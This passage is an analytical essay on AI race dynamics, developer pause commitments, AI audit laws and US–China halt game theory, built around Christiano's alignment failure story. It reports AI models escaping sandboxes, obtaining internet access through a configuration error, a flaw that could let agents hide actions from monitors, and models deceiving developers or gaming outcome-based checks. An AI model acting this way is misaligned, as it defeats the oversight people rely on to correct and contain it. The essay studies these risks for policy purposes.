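Anthropic has changed its position on pausing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. PC Gamer quotes an earlier wording that required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

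Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. In the new version, the company explains that it had previously promised to keep its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It now calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

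Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
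| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these conditions covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, so Anthropic promises no delay in the situation where a pause would hurt it most. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

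The rewrite shows that Anthropic's leaders were worried enough about the consequences of stopping alone to withdraw a promise. Their worry had not been tested, since by their own account the situation they feared had not arisen. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. He thought this explanation was oversimplified but did not seem wrong, and added that many outsiders considered the change a broken commitment.

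Anthropic also gave a reason other than profit, arguing that the world could be less safe if careful developers fell behind. A company that believes this will keep going even if it cares only about safety. Christiano's argument therefore holds even without greed, as long as each developer thinks that others will go ahead and do the job worse.

A year earlier, OpenAI had included a clause about rivals in its own policy. It announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. The announcement also attached conditions, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in full. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only in the capability area concerned, and only if it judges that this does not meaningfully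 increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that another developer's dangerous release raises the risk for everyone, so OpenAI's safeguards can then prevent less of the harm. This is the fifth premise again, that one firm's restraint achieves little if someone else has already caused most of the danger.

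The clause would still prevent the spiral in the race model, where each team cuts its safety because the other has. Two developers that both followed OpenAI's rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third developer with no such rule could lead both to lower theirs. If its safeguards stopped 60% of dangerous requests, the others could in principle drop from 95% to 61% and still count as more protective. OpenAI would also have to judge that the drop did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under its framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

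In the framework, OpenAI also promises to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause on rivals covers this level too, so competition could weaken even OpenAI's strongest safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two of the leading developers each stopped alone, at least briefly, which shows that some firms can abstain from deployment despite competition.

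In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to run in (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

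In between, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger containment that followed, including offline environments for training. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses, found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

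OpenAI accepted a real disadvantage by pausing while its rivals carried on. The pauses also resemble the repairs in Christiano's story, where people find a fault, fix it and return to work with better sensors. A company can pause for 11 days without losing its place in a race, and it can keep selling the models it has already released. The episode shows that a visible failure can stop training for a while, but it is little help in predicting whether a firm would stop for years over a danger it could not demonstrate.

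Anthropic's delay in November is harder to reconcile with the argument, because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. In a second part, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next flagship model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January.

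Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety and alignment before it trained a more powerful model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress on security by January. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time.

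So a leading developer gave up at least six weeks without a new accident or a law requiring its rivals to do the same. The premise that firms won't give up their position is too strong if taken literally, but a weaker version holds. Firms can give up weeks when they expect to stay near the front, and a delay gets harder to bear as it grows. According to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Yahoo Finance expected an extension beyond January might have effects in the second half of 2027.

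Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, two months after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Its shares rose 16% on the day of his second essay. But a broker issued a favourable rating that day and the company joined an MSCI stock index, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise, if any, came from the delay.

Investors may prefer a slower race. UA.News quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each more capable model costs far more than the last, and that investors can more easily see a path to profit if a company does not pour billions into an endless race. Suppliers have different interests. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the hardware, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Fear of missing out is therefore only one of the financial pressures on a developer,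 and it can weaken once keeping up costs too much.

It is unclear whether developers will accept worse performance to keep their systems understandable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which suggests the company thought the gain in capability was worth it. But on 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Before moving up a level, a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, starting with whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. OpenAI said it would give up superintelligence rather than human control, but no developer has yet had to make that choice.

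### Asking for a limit that binds everyone

The companies do not think voluntary pauses are enough. Researchers wanted the whole industry to agree on common safety rules, because otherwise cautious companies would lose to competitors that ignored the risks. Amodei similarly wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

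He proposed that American law require companies to assess risks before each new training run, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The law should also limit how fast AI can improve itself and hold back the most capable models until adequate safeguards are in place. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one. Amodei compared a related restriction to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

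These rules would directly address the third premise. A company that waits 90 days loses nothing to a domestic rival that must also wait. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in their model, an agreement could likewise move the teams away from a dangerous equilibrium that no team would leave on its own.

Any such limit needs a measure that works across companies. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and promised to publish its results regularly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The race model also suggests that if companies published their scores and no agreement held, the race would become more dangerous, because each company would know how close its rivals were. But without comparable figures, nobody could check that the others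 were keeping to an agreement.

The companies also have a commercial interest in some of these rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders write rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok was less suspicious because real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, he said, whereas these companies were making their case in public to people who were largely wary of them.

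Companies' public statements are weak evidence that competition leaves them no choice, since a company might say so to get rules that suit it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of what the company was willing to give up, because it lost time whether or not Congress acted.

Developers might try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competition authorities could treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was still no new law and, according to Ya Libnan, no real enforcement.

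## How regulation succeeds and still fails to protect

AI companies now ask for laws that would bind all of them, and the society in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* already has many laws. It makes people pay for the damage their drones do, signs treaties with other states and constantly upgrades its rules, and for a long time people are safe.

### Rules that people get around

Christiano covers the ordinary failures of regulation in one sentence. In some domains the rules are static and people work around them, in others corruption is endemic, and in others regulators adopt whatever policies AI-assisted lobbyists push.

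Christiano does not explain how AI would make these failures worse, but it is easy to imagine how it could. A static rule covers the problems that worried regulators when they wrote it. A planner that searches thousands of factory designs for the best return will find some that obey the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, even if nobody told it to look for loopholes. Bribery becomes less risky when outsiders cannot tell a dangerous factory from a safe one. A regulator who receives a thousand pages of forecasts in favour of a new policy can check them only with another AI system.

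The story ends in failure even though the drone rules keep changing and nothing in the story suggests that anyone has bribed or captured the regulators.

### How the drone rules work

A law against kidnapping is little use if police cannot connect the drone that did it to a person. The regulations in the story therefore make attacks traceable:

1. Cameras record what a drone does. Book-keeping, together with a complete inventory of everyone who could build a lethal drone, connects it to a person or company.
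2. That person or company pays for the damage.
3. Owners train their AI systems on results, so the payment counts as a bad result.
4. Systems that can predict the payment avoid plans that would lead to it.

The drone rules work much like making a factory pay for its pollution. An owner pays as much for a new way of hurting people as for an old one, so the rules avoid the main weakness of static ones, which is that lawmakers have to list every forbidden manoeuvre.

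In his replies to readers, Christiano went further, saying he would want every physical system he deals with to come with legal liability or a deposit, and with enough monitoring to make him confident that someone would pay. He would treat manipulative messages similarly. The sender would lose money even if defenders recognized the manipulation only afterwards, or caught only a small share of it.

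The weakness is that the owner pays only for harm that is recorded and traced to them. If a drone does harm worth *H*, the records capture a share *r* of it, and investigators trace it to the owner with probability *q*, the owner expects to pay *q* × *r* × *H*. When *q* is close to zero, a drone that steals goods worth $10,000 and does $40,000 of damage makes a profit. If new rules raise *q* to 0.9 and the records are complete, the expected bill is $36,000, and training teaches the system to leave people alone. But a system that could hide four-fifths of the damage from the records would expect to pay only $7,200, and robbery would be profitable again.

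The drone rules raise *q* and depend on *r* staying high. This is reasonable at first, because while people are building the monitoring, they understand the outside world well enough that little can go wrong without a report. That changes once machines maintain both the cameras and the accounts.

### The preference for rules that cost little

People in the story can tell when a proposed rule would make the United States less competitive, and they avoid such rules as long as they can get what they want another way.

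Expensive rules are still possible when nothing cheaper works, but people judge whether a rule works by its results. Suppose lawmakers are comparing two ways to prevent drone attacks. More cameras would cost 0.1% of national output, and requiring human engineers to understand every drone would cost 20%. If forecasts show no deaths under either rule, lawmakers will choose the cameras, and that choice won't be reckless. The more expensive rule is better only against dangers that the forecasts leave out.

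### Judging a treaty by its results

The treaties prevent "some of the worst offenses", but they do much less than a joint halt would. People can tell that the treaties "at least kind of work" because no one is dying, but they can't tell what the treaties actually do. Academics study them and sometimes suggest slight improvements, much as biologists today study a complex system they have little hope of understanding.

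One reader asked how anyone could tell that no one was dying, since the reader already depended on news sources and terrible things might be happening elsewhere unreported. This is a fair question, although today news of mass deaths usually gets out through many separate channels, including relatives, travellers and hospitals. A low death count is good evidence while those channels remain independent, but it becomes weaker evidence as the same machines come to carry all the news.

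Even an accurate count would not explain why people are safe. The treaties might be restraining every army, or no state may have had a good reason to attack yet. That safety might also disappear in the first hour of a real war. This scares people in the defence establishment, because nobody has seen a hot war between automated armies and they know one would happen extremely quickly.

### A rule that engineers must understand factories

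Suppose someone in the story proposes a law that no factory may open until human engineers can explain the purpose of every machine inside and why the designers chose it. The engineers would have to be able to check the explanation without asking an AI system.

The law would be extremely expensive. Say a company's AI produces a new factory design every day, and a team of engineers needs six months to understand one. A company with ten teams could approve 20 designs a year and would have to shelve the other 345. If the AI became twice as fast, the company could still approve only 20 of its 730 designs.

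Shareholders and people waiting for new homes would object to the law. So would the Defense Department, which buys from fully automated contractors, and cities that need drones for their own defence. Lobbyists could show accurate forecasts of the lost output and of how far the country would fall behind China, unless China adopted the same law. The law's supporters would include AI safety researchers and some defence officials, who remember what sloppily trained systems did, but they could not point to any recorded death that it would prevent.

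Christiano does not discuss such a law, but the society he describes would almost certainly reject it. It might pass a weaker version that requires a panel of engineers to rate the explanation as clear. Companies would then train AI systems to write explanations that panels rate highly, which is the same training method that caused the trouble.

A narrower law that applied only to sensors, communications and the drone records would be harder to reject. These make up a small part of the economy, so the cost would be modest, and the law would make it much harder for machines to plant weaknesses in the monitoring. Christiano could reply that sensors people understand will catch only the tricks people can think of, and that attackers improve faster than people do. That is probably right in the long run, but the law might still give people more time. The society in the story is competent enough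 that it should at least have considered such a law.

### Asking for understanding instead of results

Regulators could refuse to accept good results as proof of safety. One reader argued that complicated technology already comes in layers, and that someone understands each layer that matters. A mining robot might look like a cross between a living creature and a fractal, but people would still have reports on how well it performed for its cost.

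Christiano called this "the key question". He agreed that reports about outcomes are a kind of understanding, but said it was the kind that scared him. Systemic risks are hard to learn about from such reports, and efforts to reduce near-misses might turn them into full-blown catastrophes. Regulators learn a lot from near-misses, so if machines learn to prevent only the failures that get reported, regulators lose those warnings while the larger danger remains.

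A reader doubted that an AI car designer could hide a machine gun in a steering wheel, especially if independent suppliers made the parts. According to a reply, the designer would more likely remove metal that no crash test requires, and people would die in accidents they would have survived in a more conservatively designed car. Engineers could then add a new test and have another design ready for prototyping within a week. Even at its best, regulation by results depends on deaths that others can count, whereas an engineer who understood the car could ask about the missing metal before anyone was hurt.

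The story presents two obstacles to requiring that AI systems be understood: the cost, and the lack of an honest expert to help regulators. Christiano told Critch that aligned watchdogs, if people could build them, would explain how the sensors come to be corrupted and advise on policies to prevent it. Nobody in the story knows how to build such watchdogs, so a legislature can require explanations, but its inspectors cannot tell whether a convincing explanation is true.

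These answers are strong late in the story but weak at the beginning, when everything still more or less makes sense to people. At that point a law to keep factories understandable would impose very little burden, because most factories already would be. The burden would grow every year as rivals adopted stranger designs, and lawmakers would have to keep the law in force without any disaster to justify it. Christiano's story therefore depends on people failing to pass such a law early, when it would be easy, or passing it and later giving it up.

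### The comparison with the 2008 financial crisis

One reader was reminded of the financial crisis and wrote that the story would read about the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI". The reader asked whether Christiano had based it on the crisis.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled home loans, sold securities backed by the repayments, and then built more securities out of those. Many buyers relied on ratings from agencies that the sellers paid. Like the investors in the story, they trusted a score because they could not assess the investments themselves.

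In both cases some people saw trouble coming. In *Stupid versus Evil*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) rejects the claim that no one could have foreseen the crisis, citing conversations she had in November 2007 and March 2008 which showed that many people knew what was happening to the banks. She also criticizes the attempt to make mortgage risk international instead of local, which she expects to undermine cooperation. Once a bank sells a loan, a stranger bears the loss if the borrower cannot repay.

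The drone rules do the opposite by making whoever causes harm bear its cost. Christiano's society still fails, even though these rules correct one of the faults that Bryson sees in the mortgage market.

The mortgage crisis differs from Christiano's story in that its losses became visible, while the story's final failure leaves no trace in any report. When borrowers stop paying, the losses eventually appear in somebody's accounts. According to Econlib, an online economics library, home sales began to slow in late 2006, and several major lenders went bankrupt early in 2007, including New Century Financial, the largest in the market for risky mortgages. By the spring of 2008 the trouble had reached Wall Street investment banks. Regulators had well over a year of public warnings before the worst of the crisis that autumn.

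People could also establish afterwards what had gone wrong. The economists Miller, Zhang and Rastapana argue that confidence in the securities collapsed for good reasons, not out of panic. Their evidence includes the money the US Treasury had to put into banks in 2008 and the large fines banks later paid for mis-selling. Courts could investigate because people had written the contracts and others could still read them. A mortgage security also doesn't change its behaviour when an examiner arrives, although the bankers who design it may. The crisis is therefore much closer to the Ponzi scheme at the start of the story than to the ending.

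### What current rules require

Most existing rules for advanced AI require companies to report on themselves, and the newer ones increasingly involve outsiders.

| What it requires | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and the developer's own risk assessments | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the 2026 Omnibus delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses |
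| Reports | California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 |
| Reports and a single outside audit | New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Reports and a yearly outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026; main duties start January 2028 |
| Standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration due to start January 2029, with some deadlines since brought forward |
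| Internal controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee | White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| Outside evaluators based inside the company | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI; an option in a California executive order | No legal duty |

Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits of AI developers. New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois places the heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that defines their thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes their safeguards, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The auditors check whether the company follows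 that framework. A company that follows a weak framework could presumably pass, and the auditors would not have to understand how its models work.

Illinois also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade oversight, outside a controlled test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is close to what goes wrong in Christiano's story. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that the incident happened, so they never begin if the deception succeeds.

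California's new laws focus on who may carry out audits. Auditors must register with the state, keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid evaluating their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that companies do not have to commission an audit, but that having one can reduce their legal liability for harm. This could weaken the kind of feedback that makes the drone rules work, because a company that expects to pay less for harm has less reason to prevent it. Reducing liability in return for an audit therefore makes sense only if the audits are good.

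It is not yet clear what a good audit would measure. The industry group TechNet complained during the debate over Illinois's law that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of another technology trade group, said lawmakers first needed to define what an audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his state was considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before 2008.

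The White House accord leaves these questions to the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that six companies signed. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outsider, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose own company sells such audits, calls this arrangement a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors.

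The preference for rules that impose little burden is visible in current American politics. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A month earlier, it had told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

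Schruers's group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Lawmakers can still cite an estimate of what the rules cost, but they have no comparable estimate for a catastrophe that an audit might prevent. Lawmakers in the story have the same difficulty, although their forecasts are better.

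The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. This does not contradict Christiano, because the law mostly requires companies to write down their plans and follow them. A law that forced companies to give up a large advantage would better test his claim.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act, as two House members introduced it in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of the three speakers at the December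 panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

None of the rules in the table requires anyone to understand how a model reaches its decisions. Such a requirement would rule out the most capable models today, because no developer can fully explain how its own models work. The limits OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November come closer to requiring this, but they are only a proposal.

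Evaluators based inside companies could help without going that far. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI said it would do the same. California's governor has also asked for options that include placing state-approved verifiers at the leading companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could check outcomes more independently by choosing which records to read instead of relying on the company's summary. But if a company's own engineers do not understand a model, the same access will not be enough for an evaluator to understand it.

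## How rivalry between states rules out a halt

A legislature can make every company in its own country slow down but has no authority over a foreign army. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, this limit matters most when people are frightened enough to want to stop and still able to. By then the decision depends on two governments, and Christiano describes only the American side, in a few sentences spread across the plot.

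### A war that nobody can picture

In Christiano's story, machine learning helps the US Department of Defense decide which drones to buy and how to deploy them, but the department's officials still cannot picture the next war. They try to keep pace with China instead of slowing down.

Christiano does not explain why ignorance makes states move faster. A plausible reason is that officials who don't know what will decide the next war can't choose what to prioritize, so their safest policy is to match China in everything. If they knew that submarines would decide it, they could ask for submarines and ignore most of the economy.

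The story also mentions a long war in which each side tries to disrupt the other's industry. In such a war, a factory that makes robots for other factories is a military asset, because it can replace what the enemy destroys. This helps explain why closing civilian factories would weaken the army.

Later, automated procurement systems buy the army's weapons. Commanders who no longer understand the army have to judge it mainly by war games, although they have already seen drones cheat in one.

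Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, described a similar danger in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that armed forces pursuing technological superiority would introduce complex and opaque systems, and would sometimes lose control of them through accidents, unexpected interactions or sabotage. Superiority might deter an enemy from attacking, but it would not prevent accidents. Such accidents would give commanders a reason to investigate, whereas the army in Christiano's story raises less concern because it keeps producing good results until the end.

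### The choice to stop

While a shutdown is still possible, people could scrap the new factories or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. Leaving them idle is fairly modest, since nobody would have to give up AI for good. But a country that did this alone would be resigning itself to "military irrelevance".

A simple game shows how two governments might fail to stop even if both wanted to. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are illustrative.

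| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| United States continues | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If China halts, the United States gets 14 by continuing and 10 by halting. If China continues, the United States gets 6 by continuing and 2 by halting. Continuing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore continue and get 6, although each would get 10 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a government that was certain its rival would halt would still continue.

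A country in the lead would be relying on machines that its own people do not understand, and it would suffer too if they got out of control. The 14 leaves out this risk. Suppose that including it lowers the figure to 9. A government that expects its rival to halt now prefers to halt as well, because 10 is more than 9. If it expects its rival to continue, it still continues, because 6 is more than 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which a joint halt and a race are both stable.

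The assurance game still requires a lot of trust. If a government thinks its rival will halt with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from halting and 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from continuing. Halting is better only if *p* is above 0.8. Two governments that each gave the other a 75% chance of halting would both continue.

### Which game the story describes

Christiano describes what would happen to a country that halted while China continued. His description fits both games, because a country that halts alone gets a payoff of 2 in each. He does not say what the United States would do if it knew that China had stopped.

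The wording fits the assurance game better. Defence officials want the boom in the United States to keep pace with China's, and they fear being a few years behind. The shutdown passage also presents China's participation as the missing condition, which would be odd if the Americans intended to carry on regardless. Still, a government that has seen forecasts of its own irrelevance can easily imagine its rival becoming irrelevant instead, and some officials would surely be tempted to carry on even if China stopped.

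People may also not want even a joint halt very much, since they are getting new homes and great products and most are happy. If they valued a joint halt at 5 instead of 10, both countries would prefer to continue together, and neither would gain from a treaty to stop. Rivalry would then be a convenient excuse for continuing rather than the real reason. Christiano's sentence about China does not settle which it is, because he mentions the homes and products immediately afterward.

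### How opacity changes the payoffs

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and people in the story judge danger mostly by results, which look excellent. If a catastrophe is worth 0, a state's expected payoff from continuing alone is 14 multiplied by its perceived chance of avoiding one. For simplicity, this calculation leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

| Perceived risk of continuing alone | Payoff from continuing alone | Trust needed for a halt |
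|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 9.8 | 95% |
| 36% | 9 | 80% |
| 50% | 7 | 57% |

A government that puts the risk at 10% thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true risk is 50% and it is really in an assurance game. Diplomats could spend years building trust between two such governments without securing a halt, and evidence of the danger would help much more.

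If the payoffs reflect the story's actual ending, and one country's machines are enough to cause the catastrophe, every outcome except a joint halt is worth 0 to both countries. Continuing then always yields 0, while halting yields 10 if the other country also halts and 0 otherwise. A government that knew this would lose nothing by halting, even alone, so the race depends on people not knowing how it will end.

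The forecasts in the story make a halt even harder. AI systems can show in detail what would happen to a country that stopped its factories, and this forecast may well be accurate. Such forecasts would also reveal a catastrophe that showed up on camera, so people would avoid it, but they miss a failure that corrupts the cameras themselves. Governments deciding whether to stop therefore have detailed evidence of the harm stopping would do, but no reports of the danger of continuing.

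### Checking that the other side has stopped

A complete shutdown is easier to check than most rules about AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers by satellite without understanding the missiles' guidance systems. Inspectors could similarly tell that a factory was idle from its low power use and lack of shipments, without knowing what its robots were for.

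A partial halt is much harder to verify than a full one. Suppose the treaty allowed factories to make medicines and household goods but no weapons. Late in the story, inspectors would have to ask another AI system what a factory was making. Each government would need to trust its own inspection system as well as the other government, and the AI running the factory and the AI inspecting it might both be trying to make everything look fine.

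People in the story judge existing treaties by counting deaths. That would not work for a halt either, because a country could secretly keep its factories running without killing anyone.

How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat depends on how much a head start is worth. If the original payoffs are yearly and a treaty is meant to last ten years, a country that keeps it gets 100 in total. A country that cheats from the start gets 14 a year until its rival finds out and restarts, then 6 a year. If the cheating stays hidden for *d* years, the total is 14*d* + 6(10 − *d*), or 60 + 8*d*, which exceeds 100 only when *d* is more than five.

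Five years would be ample time for inspectors to detect cheating, but the calculation assumes that the honest country can catch up at once. In the story it might never catch up, so inspectors would probably have to detect cheating within months, and the treaty would have to let the honest country restart quickly. A treaty that scrapped the factories would be riskier in this respect than one that left them idle.

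This favours an early halt, while people still understand the sensors that would verify it. Early on, however, the reasons for stopping are weaker.

### Why no war breaks out

One reader noticed that the armies in the story fight only simulated wars, and thought real wars were quite likely. Rapid technological change gives countries real or perceived temporary advantages, which tempt them to take risks. Nuclear weapons may have prevented a major war for seventy years, but a country might learn to shoot down missiles or stop their launch. The reader also suspected that the long peace was largely luck.

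Christiano replied that the lack of a war mostly continues the recent trend. He allowed that one might break out before things heat up, and pointed out that the takeoff would feel much shorter than seventy years. He accepted that the peaceful record might be partly luck. But he was extremely sceptical of a related argument about observer selection, which says that the record looks peaceful partly because a major war would have killed the people who might have studied it.

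The short period helps less if takeoff also makes war more likely. With a 1% chance of major war each year, the risk over three years would be about 3%. If the yearly chance rose to 10%, the risk would be about 27%. A country that expected to become irrelevant might also attack while it still had a chance. So a peaceful takeoff is plausible but far from assured.

Peace also makes the story more plausible, because a war would be the first real test of the automated armies and might expose weaknesses that the war games had missed. Any survivors could then have a warning in time to act. But a war could equally push both sides to hand over more control to AI, because neither would want human commanders to slow its defence.

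Readers of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* discussed how this might happen even with AI systems that mostly try to do what their governments want. One commenter imagined military systems that are much worse at bargaining than their owners believe. The systems, acting in good faith, convince their owners to make hair-trigger commitments. When something sets these off, the war moves too fast for people to intervene.

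Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, doubted that governments would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger of doing so. The commenter answered that leaders might see a system succeed in many other areas and wrongly assume it was good at this too, especially if competition left little time for testing, which seems a realistic mistake. The commenter added that militaries have trusted overconfident bureaucracies before.

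### Asking AI to negotiate a halt

Another reader thought the shutdown passage described the best point to intervene. The reader suggested that governments could at least try to use AI negotiators to broker an agreement to stop development until people understood AI better, and that AI-designed systems could help enforce the agreement. The reader asked whether anything made this infeasible.

Christiano answered that he did not think it was. It was not the intervention he focused on most, but he said it "may be the easiest way to avoid this failure". He also saw it as an important way for advance preparation to pay off, since governments would have better reasons to agree if researchers understood alignment better and could anticipate the problems.

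In Christiano's story, rivalry explains why neither country stops alone, but he doesn't claim that it makes a joint halt impossible. The society he describes is more competent than he expected the real one to be, and its states already sign treaties. He doesn't say whether they tried to negotiate a halt.

AI negotiators could be useful because the United States and China would not start from equal positions. Suppose the United States is ahead, so that freezing the race is worth 13 to it and only 5 to China, while racing is worth 6 to each. China would refuse a simple halt. If the United States handed over benefits worth 3, it would get 10 and China would get 8, so both would do better than by racing. A negotiator searching through thousands of packages of trade, technology and security guarantees might find one that both would accept.

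The AI negotiators might be as misaligned as the other AI systems. If developers train them to produce treaties that governments rate highly, they might produce treaties that only look effective. Having AI enforce a treaty permanently would carry the same risk as the automated law enforcement that already protects people from drones. A short treaty to leave the factories idle would be safer, because people could read it and check most of it without AI.

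In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. No later order or retraining can change that purpose. This permanence removes the temptation to cheat, but it would be disastrous if the two systems had designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves.

The AI 2027 scenario has one ending in which the race continues and another in which developers slow down. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown, while acknowledging that the scenario's creators did not mean the slowdown to be realistic. Because this judgment is about one particular slowdown, it is weaker evidence against a simple agreement to stop, which would not require anyone to solve alignment first.

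### Whether the great powers could force a slowdown

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that a slowdown seems absurdly ambitious because it would mean persuading a massive number of people that AI is dangerous, including AI professors who are hard to convince.

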